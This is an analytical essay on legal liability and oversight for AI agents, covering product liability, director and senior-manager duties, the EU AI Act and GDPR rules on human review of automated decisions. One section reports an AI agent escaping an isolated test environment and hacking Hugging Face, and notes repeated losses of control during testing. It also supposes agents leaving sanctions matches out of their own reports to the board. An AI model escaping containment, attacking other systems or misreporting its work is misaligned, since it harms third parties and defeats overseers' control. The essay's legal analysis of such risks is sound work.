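Under English animal law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful she was, while the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only in narrower circumstances, which normally require her to have known of the characteristic that made it dangerous. If courts treated agents like dogs, the company would be liable once it knew that its agents trusted unverified websites, which would give it another reason not to find out. Treating agents like tigers would remove that incentive, but agents that order toner don't seem dangerous enough to justify it. Both models also make the keeper liable, and in the purchasing example the keeper is the deployer, even though the vendor and model developer can go on changing the agents' behaviour long after the sale.

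### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, broadly meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage. She does not have to prove carelessness.

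Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells somebody else's product under its own name. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a claimant might pursue both the vendor of the purchasing agents and the model developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also pursue the importer. A company that only uses the agents is not liable under the directive, but it could be if it built or substantially modified them.

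The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If the claimant shows her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

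But the directive covers a narrow range of damage, and only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. They cannot recover for purely financial loss. The directive exists mainly to protect people from unsafe products, and leaves businesses to divide financial risks among themselves by contract.

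The stationery firm therefore has no claim under it, because the firm is a business and has lost only money. The firm also has no contract with the vendor. Alice's case would be little stronger in the EU. Z is a company, and the agent exposed its customers' documents but did not destroy them. The customers' losses from identity theft are financial, though data protection law might help them.

Foreseeability also matters for defective products, because a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers may try this defence when an agent does something new, but claimants can answer, as some of IMDA's lawyers did, that agents are known to be unpredictable.

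### Should liability be strict?

Singapore has no comparable product liability law for AI, and IMDA's lawyers disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. One version they discussed would let a victim claim against any member of a defined group, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, without having to work out which of them was at fault. The members would then divide the cost among themselves.

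Opponents fear unlimited liability because harm from an agent, unlike harm from a faulty kettle, may spread widely and unpredictably. Companies might then keep useful products off the market. Contributors to the paper included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, though it doesn't attribute the objection to anyone. The objection is serious if strict liability covers everything an agent does, but much weaker if liability is limited. The lawyers suggested capping the amount, covering only high-risk uses or consumer products, or ending liability after one or two steps in the chain of harm. Under a one-step limit, Z might recover its losses but its customers might not.

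Another objection is that strict liability treats a company that invested in testing and safeguards the same as one that did not. Some of the lawyers answered that even a careful company chose to release or use something it knew to be unpredictable. A careful company also pays less under the same rule if its precautions reduce harm. If each bad order costs $500, a company whose agents make two a day pays $1,000 a day, while one that has cut them to one every five days pays an average of $100 a day. The objection is stronger when precautions work but luck largely determines which company causes harm, as with a rare disaster that could bankrupt either one.

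A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that companies deploying an AI model be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Its author expects this to make companies reduce harm instead of building bureaucratic processes that shield them from blame. Negligence law does risk encouraging such processes, and 2,000 approvals in the manager's name are a good example. But strict liability weakens accountability in one way, because a court no longer needs to examine how the company set up the workflow, as it would in a negligence claim.

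### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a wrong against the public at large, rather than for negligence, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

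Bonta's account of what OpenAI did wrong still reads much like a negligence claim. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, deliberately left out safeguards during testing, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The suit also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety.

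The distinction between type and manner helps him here. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. OpenAI might not have foreseen how they would get out or whom they would attack. But when a company tells AI models to hack, damage to other people's computer systems is an obvious type of harm to guard against, much more obvious than it is for an assistant that books classes.

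OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) writes that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. The objection may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps. If every lab knew of the problem, the harm was easier to foresee, though it might also suggest that no reasonable precaution would have solved the problem. Strengthening safeguards afterwards does not prove that the earlier ones were inadequate.

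No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, return money that people lost and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the other orders could matter far more.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself. According to the suit, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. A court can compel a fuller answer, including about who decided to run the tests and what they knew. In June, Florida filed a separate suit over harm to consumers against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

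## The personal duties of directors, officers and senior managers

Florida's suit is unusual because it names OpenAI's chief executive as well as the company. When only a company pays, the loss falls on its shareholders, and the people who decided to deploy the agents may lose nothing. Some laws hold those people personally responsible. These laws differ mainly in how they treat someone who didn't know what was happening, and in a fully agentic workflow possibly no one knows.

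There will at least be a human to pursue. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and Germany requires the same of management board members. A British company needs at least one human director. These rules don't stop a human director from leaving all the work to software.

### What Delaware expects of a board

The main duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 a Delaware judge considered whether its directors should have prevented this. According to Cadwalader, later case law requires directors to set up a system of reporting or controls, monitor it, and deal with any "red flags" suggesting misconduct. Shareholders enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf, and any money they recover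 goes to the company. An outsider such as the stationery firm can't enforce the duty.

Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones do, so shareholders have to show bad faith. Goodwin (2019) explains this as directors being "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignoring red flags. The judge in Caremark called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

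*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is one of the few cases in which shareholders got past the first stage. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts that three people died and that the company recalled everything it had made, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill* notes the shareholder's claim that the minutes of that year's board meetings never mentioned these reports.

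Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court did not accept Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food safety regulations as evidence that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Managers reported to the board on "operational issues", but the managers decided whether to include food safety. The court held that Caremark "would be a chimera" if such reports were enough for something "essential and mission critical", according to JD Supra. It required only that a board "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" (quoted by Jones Day) to have a reasonable monitoring and reporting system. The case later settled, so no court decided whether Blue Bell's directors had tried.

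### A board that reads only its agents' reports

Suppose the purchasing company is a Delaware corporation, and each quarter its agents write the board a short report on their own work. One day they buy from a supplier that is under American sanctions. The government fines the company and the shareholders sue the directors. (The payment to the fraudster would make a weaker case, because Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business losses.)

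The shareholders could first argue that the board never set up a proper reporting system. The directors would point to the quarterly reports. Blue Bell is a close parallel because its managers could leave listeria out of what they told the board, just as these agents can leave out a sanctions match. If nobody required the reports to cover sanctions, the shareholders have a reasonable argument. They would still have to persuade the court that sanctions are critical to this business, which would be easy for an importer of electronic components but hard for a company that mostly buys toner.

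The directors might reply that they relied on what they were told. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, its employees or carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is none of those people, so unless an officer presented the agent's report as his own, the directors would have to argue that it counted as a company record. That argument is possible but untested for a document that no human had checked.

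A claim based on red flags would be harder to prove. Human managers at Blue Bell had received ten listeria reports, whereas a sanctions match might pass from the second agent to the fourth without any person reading it. If the quarterly report omits the match, the directors have not ignored a warning. A warning could still come from outside, perhaps in a letter from the company's bank, and directors who read it and carried on as before would face a serious risk of liability.

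The shareholders then have to prove bad faith. A board that asked its internal auditors to check 50 orders a quarter would almost certainly be safe, even if the auditors missed every bad one, because it had tried. Directors who simply believed the agents' reports would probably be safe too, unless someone had told them that nobody was checking. The duty therefore gives a board good reason to arrange some human checking of its agents, but very little reason to find out whether the checking works.

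### Officers are closer to the work

In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time that a company's officers, not just its directors, have a duty of oversight. McDonald's shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of failing to deal with signs of widespread sexual harassment, and the judge refused to dismiss the claim against him. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes the officers' duty as comparable to the directors' duty.

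Five weeks later he did dismiss the claims against the directors. The shareholders' criticisms of how the directors responded to the red flags were not enough to suggest bad faith, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023). A director who responds poorly to a warning faces much less legal risk than one who does not respond at all.

McDermott Will & Schulte's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes that an officer's duty depends more on the job than a director's does. A chief executive has to watch the whole company, while a head of purchasing mainly has to watch purchasing. Part of the judge's reasoning in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) was that directors meet a few times a year, so they depend on the officers who run the company from day to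 day for the information they need.

This helps with the purchasing company. The manager with 30 minutes a day is probably too junior to be an officer, but whoever gave her the job may well be one, and he knows how little time she has. A claim against him would reach somebody with the power to change the workflow, rather than the manager in the moral crumple zone. But the shareholders would again have to prove bad faith, and if human staff no longer handle the orders, no buyer will tell him that a supplier looks odd.

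### Naming the manager in advance

Britain takes a different approach to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can take action against her personally for failing to take the steps they could reasonably expect of her to stop the breach "occurring or continuing", as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The regulators don't have to prove that she acted in bad faith.

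One early penalty followed the bank TSB's move to a new computer platform in 2018, which left many customers unable to use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank had tested those assurances. A manager who relies only on her AI agents' reports of their own performance is accepting much the same sort of assurance.

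Identifying the responsible manager is harder with AI than with a single IT project. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, have said that firms don't need a separate senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall on whoever runs operations, but doubt that other senior managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to that person or to the head of risk. Each would have to take reasonable steps over the AI used in their own area. If a bank used the purchasing workflow, its regulators might question several people, all senior to the manager whose name is on the approvals.

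What counts as a reasonable step is less clear. Addleshaw Goddard infer from older cases that managers should think carefully about what a tool is for and what it depends on, look at how it was tested and approved, and then monitor it. They also give a hard example, in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after advisers have warned her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days. 95% of decisions are the same as before, but in the other 5% of cases the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard see strong arguments that she is not personally culpable for approving it, but think the point is arguable.

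The example leaves out what she did after approving the tool. If the tool decides 10,000 cases a month, it fails about 500 customers in the first month. Her original approval may have been sensible, but if the complaints arrived and she left the tool running for another six months, she let the breach continue. A test based on reasonable steps can distinguish taking a risk on new technology from later neglect, which is a considerable advantage.

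### The Mills Review and autonomous AI

In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. He describes five roles a human can have. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant decides on the recommendations it makes. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors results while the AI acts within agreed limits. In a fully agentic workflow, the human is either an observer or an approver who authorises actions without checking them.

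According to TLT, Mills thinks the Senior Managers Regime can cope with the first three roles but comes under strain in the last two. In those roles, the AI's decisions may be so opaque, and its behaviour may have drifted so far since it was last tested, that the FCA will struggle to identify who was responsible in practice. Senior managers may also find it harder to exercise "meaningful human control" and to prove that they did, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). Mills also does not treat a human in the loop as a safeguard in itself.

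He still recommends keeping the regime. The firms and others he consulted wanted to know how to apply it, but didn't ask him to change it. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes his position that "firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes", even when they don't directly control parts of a model's behaviour.

That sounds stricter than the reasonable steps test, under which a manager can have a good defence even if the outcome was terrible. The two are consistent if "accountable" has the meaning Bovens gave it. The manager must answer to the FCA for whatever the agents did, including what she could not have predicted, and her answer may be good enough to spare her a penalty. But Mills worries that she will be unable to give one because nobody can reconstruct why the AI acted as it did, in which case the regime may identify a person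 who must answer but has no useful explanation to give.

In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, with governance and accountability as one of three themes (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA added that when a firm uses agentic AI, the regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). This establishes who has to answer, but gives a head of operations no guidance on how many of 2,000 orders someone should check.

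### Hong Kong: no blaming the machine

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has held a similar position for years. It sent every bank's chief executive a letter setting out 12 principles and stressing that directors and senior managers remain accountable for AI-driven decisions, according to Asian Private Banker's *HKMA stresses senior management accountability for AI-driven decisions*. In August 2024 it extended this to generative AI that deals with customers, saying that boards and senior management should "remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes" (quoted by Shen in the *South China Morning Post*).

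Raymond Chan, an HKMA executive director, said at a conference in 2026 that if the HKMA finds problems with a bank's internal controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused them (The Standard (2026)).

Shen describes the Hong Kong guidelines as non-binding, and the phrase "remain accountable" doesn't specify what a director must do or what happens to her if she fails. The HKMA can still act on poor controls through its ordinary supervision of banks. In its 2024 guidance, it also asks banks to keep a human in the loop for customer-facing generative AI, according to MyComplianceOffice. A bank that let agents deal with customers entirely by themselves would therefore hold its directors accountable for a process over which they had given up the control the HKMA wanted them to keep.

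### Guilty because he could have stopped it

American criminal law goes further for a few kinds of business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, wrote to him about the problem, and found rodents there again the next year. Park said he had given the problem to capable subordinates and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him anyway, and the court fined him $250.

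The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he meant any harm or knew about the rodents. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. But Acme had already had similar trouble in Philadelphia, and the court thought this had warned him that he couldn't rely on his system of delegation.

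Suppose the purchasing company makes food and its agents buy contaminated spice from a supplier nobody has inspected. Its president would be in much the same position as Park. She may never have heard of the supplier and may have had no way to predict what the agents would do, but she would not have been powerless, because she could have kept them away from food ingredients or insisted that a human approve new suppliers. Königs's careless engineer had the same kind of power, although Königs also required carelessness for blame.

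Convicting someone who may have done nothing blameworthy is hard to defend in general. Courts have mostly kept the doctrine to laws that protect public health and safety, and no comparable law covers buying toner. Penalties under the doctrine can include prison. Two executives of an egg company whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 were sentenced to three months, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

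| Rule | Who can be liable or held to account | What triggers action | Does it help not to have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | Directors, and officers mainly within their own areas | Bad faith | Usually, if there was some reporting system |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | The senior manager for the area | A breach she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop | Only if reasonable steps would not have told her |
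| HKMA guidance | A bank's board and senior management | Poor controls, through ordinary supervision | Blaming the machine doesn't help |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | An executive with authority over the activity | A violation she had the power to prevent or correct | No |

### Better controls or a paid scapegoat?

The case for naming a manager is that she will insist on proper controls if her own career depends on them. Some evidence suggests that managers take this threat seriously. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee appears to have heard that unclear standards and fear of personal liability may be putting some firms off AI. Financial firms have an interest in saying this, and a manager who refuses to use AI has not built better controls for it. But people would have little reason to complain if they thought the regime was a formality.

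Fear can also lead firms to adopt the wrong controls. If a firm can't work out who would be responsible for a loss caused by somebody else's agent, Mills expects it to demand human confirmation at every step of a transaction. At the purchasing company, that would mean 2,000 clicks a day and would put the manager back in the moral crumple zone.

A firm could also pay somebody to take the risk. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff, but a higher salary beforehand can have a similar effect. If a manager thought she had a 1% chance each year of an £80,000 fine, an extra £800 a year would cover the expected cost. She would want more than that, because she would also risk her reputation and a ban from working in finance, which would hurt far more than the fine. Even so, Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the £48.65 million that regulators had fined TSB itself.

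Whether she is a scapegoat depends on what she could have done. The British regime puts the duty on people who run a part of the business, and someone in that position can set payment limits, hire auditors or turn the agents off. Naming the purchasing manager instead would let the regulator punish someone who could do none of these things. The FCA now wants firms to notify it of some senior appointments instead of seeking its approval, which lawyers warn could let in "bad apples" (Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*). The change would also give the FCA less chance to check, before anything goes wrong, whether the person named has the power to do the job.

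The incentive to stay ignorant, which negligence law also creates, is harder to remove. In Delaware, an officer who never orders an audit of the agents may never see a red flag that she could be liable for ignoring. The British test is better because a regulator can treat the audit as a reasonable step that the manager failed to take. But she will worry about that only if she expects the regulator to look. Abarca's fine came seven years after the regime began and was among the first imposed on a senior manager under it.

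## What EU law asks of an organisation that deploys AI agents

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, puts its duties mainly on organisations, and many of those duties apply before anything goes wrong. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in its work. In the purchasing example, the software vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer.

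Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, so a great deal depends on what the company uses its agents for.

### Buying toner and screening job applicants

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* gives the areas on that list, which do not include buying office supplies such as toner: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

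Suppose the company also uses five such agents to hire people. The first works out what a vacancy requires, the second filters applications, the third questions candidates by email, the fourth ranks them and the fifth sends rejections and offers. They handle 2,000 applications a day, and a human resources (HR) manager has 30 minutes to approve the results. This workflow is high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. A provider can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as one that ranks applicants does.

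The boundary is less clear in other cases. The employment category includes "access to self-employment", so purchasing agents that chose between freelance translators might be high-risk, although the company would probably still think of them as purchasing agents. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classification. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) explain that the guidelines clarify existing duties without adding new ones.

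A few rules do apply to the toner workflow. The company must help its staff learn about AI, though since July 2026 it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge. The vendor must design the third agent so that a supplier's salesperson knows she is dealing with a machine. The Act also bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, for everyone. But it does not oblige the company to have a human watch the payments. The European Commission (2025) repeats an estimate, made at the time of the original proposal, that 85% of AI systems would remain unregulated.

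This is reasonable because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a payment to a fraudster mostly harms the company that made it. But it also means that in most office workflows, the Act does nothing to make the nominal owner accountable in more than name.

### No separate rules for agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, which are not a separate category. The high-risk duties therefore apply to an agent only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose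 AI systems. The Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

EU legislators amended the Act a few months later but left the main articles on deployers and human oversight unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mentions "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

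Classifying a system by its intended purpose works well for software that does one job. But a new instruction can give a general-purpose agent a different job, and the Act deals with this by changing who counts as the provider.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, in the European Commission's text, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the vendor sold its agents only for purchasing and the HR department used them on job applications, the company would become the provider of a recruitment system. It would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, build in human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

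The original vendor must then help, which since the 2026 amendments explicitly includes handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms may be enough to exempt the vendor, and the company would then have to document a system it did not build and may be unable to inspect.

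The company can fairly bear these duties because it chose the new use, perhaps against the vendor's warning. In practice, though, nobody may notice that the company has made this choice. On a plain reading of the text, an HR officer who asks a general-purpose agent to rank 300 CVs may have made her employer a provider, and probably no one has told her.

### The duties of a deployer

If the company had instead bought agents that the vendor sold for recruitment, it would be an ordinary deployer. Most of a deployer's duties are in Article 26 of the European Commission's text. The last column shows how they apply to an HR manager who approves everything without reading it.

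| Duty | What the company must do | Can it comply with an overseer who reads nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Take measures to ensure that it uses the system as the provider's instructions require | Only if they don't call for real review |
| Oversight | Assign it to people with competence, training, authority and support | On paper |
| Input data | Use relevant and representative data, so far as it controls the data | Yes, if others check the data |
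| Monitoring | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | Only if somebody else does it |
| Suspension | Stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk | Only if somebody notices the risk |
| Incidents | Report a serious incident immediately once it has identified one | Only if somebody identifies it |
| Logs | Keep those under its control for at least six months | Yes, software can do this |
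| Information | Tell workers and applicants that it is using the system on them | Yes |

Like Delaware's rule on red flags, the duty to suspend the system would on its own give a company a reason not to look for problems. The monitoring duty weakens that incentive, since a company that never examines its rejections can't easily claim to have monitored them. How much it must examine depends largely on the provider's instructions, and a provider selling labour-saving software has a commercial reason to keep those instructions undemanding.

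The overseer also has to be human. A company could not meet this duty with a classifier like Anthropic's alone, though it could, and probably should, use one as well.

### Can a company comply on paper?

The provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Article 14, in the European Commission's text, the system must enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

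- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

An overseer must be *able* to do all of these things, but a system can have an excellent override that nobody has ever used. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, such as live facial recognition. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Legislators evidently could have required a check of every result in recruitment too, but chose not to. A human who observes the hiring agents and can stop them may therefore satisfy the AI Act, even if she doesn't examine individual applications.

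The HR manager who has 0.9 seconds per application is in a weaker position than such an observer, because she spends that time clicking. Three phrases in the text could count against her employer. Overseers must have "the necessary support", which should include enough time, and must be able to "duly monitor" the system. The oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". I expect a regulator would find that her employer fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

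The company would answer that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources, and that no article sets a minimum time per decision. No court has ruled on this. For now, many companies seem to be preparing only the paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams assume an organisation chart proves they have assigned oversight. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could settle how much time and information an overseer needs.

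The reference to automation bias is unlikely to help much, because being aware of the bias doesn't give an overseer more time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The criticism fits the HR manager well. She approves everything mainly because of her workload, and her employer, not the vendor, sets that workload.

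### Who has to assess the impact beforehand

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Under Article 27, the assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, whom the system may harm, how humans will oversee it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the authorities of the results. This record could be valuable because it shows what the organisation knew and decided before any harm occurred.

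The duty covers far fewer organisations than Article 26 does. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* explains that, for most Annex III uses, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies providing public services. It also applies to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services. A city that screened applicants with the five agents would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, though the applicants would face much the same risks.

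### When the duties start, and what a breach costs

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

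If a vendor puts a recruitment system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The date that counts is when the vendor sold the first unit of that type and model, so a company could buy an identical copy in 2029 and still have none of these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The exemption may matter less for agents than for other software, because vendors often replace the underlying language model, and a regulator could well treat that as a significant change.

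A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to slightly larger firms. One of these larger firms with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million. Breaches of Article 27 do not carry this fine, so penalties for skipping an impact assessment depend mainly on national law.

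The fine falls on the company, as the deployer. The Act sets no separate penalty for the HR manager, and it requires her employer to give her authority and support. These rules give her some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, although her employer could still blame her internally.

### Decisions that are automated in substance

Rejected applicants don't have to wait until 2027, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several EU laws that apply to agents alongside the AI Act, and the GDPR is the most important of them here. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

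Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it or where the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company avoid the rule with a single click. Green found the same loophole in many oversight policies.

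The EU's Court of Justice also looked at substance in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

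This reasoning could apply to the vendor of the hiring agents if the vendor runs them and employers follow their rankings. But the court did not specify how strongly a human must rely on a score. According to the national court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so it is less clear whether the reasoning would apply if a reviewer departed from the ranking in, say, a fifth of cases.

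In April 2023, Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled on a case closer to rubber-stamp oversight. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications. Uber had to produce evidence of the review, and a list of approvals would not have been enough.

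### What counts as meaningful involvement in Britain

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has given more detailed criteria. Its guidance on AI expects reviewers to:

- check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely;
- have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against it;
- weigh and interpret it, considering all the available data and other relevant factors.

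If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. High agreement alone doesn't prove this, since reviewers should usually agree with a good system. The test is useful because the employer has to show what its reviewers did.

Britain has since loosened the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The Act still treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a company needs to know whether its reviewers meet that standard.

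On any of these criteria, the HR manager's approvals achieve nothing. Even if she reviewed ten applications properly, the other 1,990 decisions would be solely automated. Her employer would do better to admit this and rely on one of the exceptions. The 2018 guidelines accept that automated sifting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. The company would then need people to handle challenges. If 3% of applicants asked for human intervention and each case took 20 minutes, the work would take 20 hours a day and require two to three full-time reviewers. They would examine the cases that applicants cared about most, and could explain their decisions.

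The AI Act and the GDPR therefore set different tests for human involvement. An observer with a stop button may provide adequate oversight under the AI Act, but every rejection the system sends is still a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. They were one part of a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Another part is a proposal to reword Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier for employers to use, but a token click would still not count as human involvement.

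Article 22 offers little help in the purchasing example because the GDPR protects people, not companies. A stationery seller who trades under her own name might be able to use Article 22 if losing the contract affected her seriously enough, but an incorporated firm could not.

### Explanations without compensation

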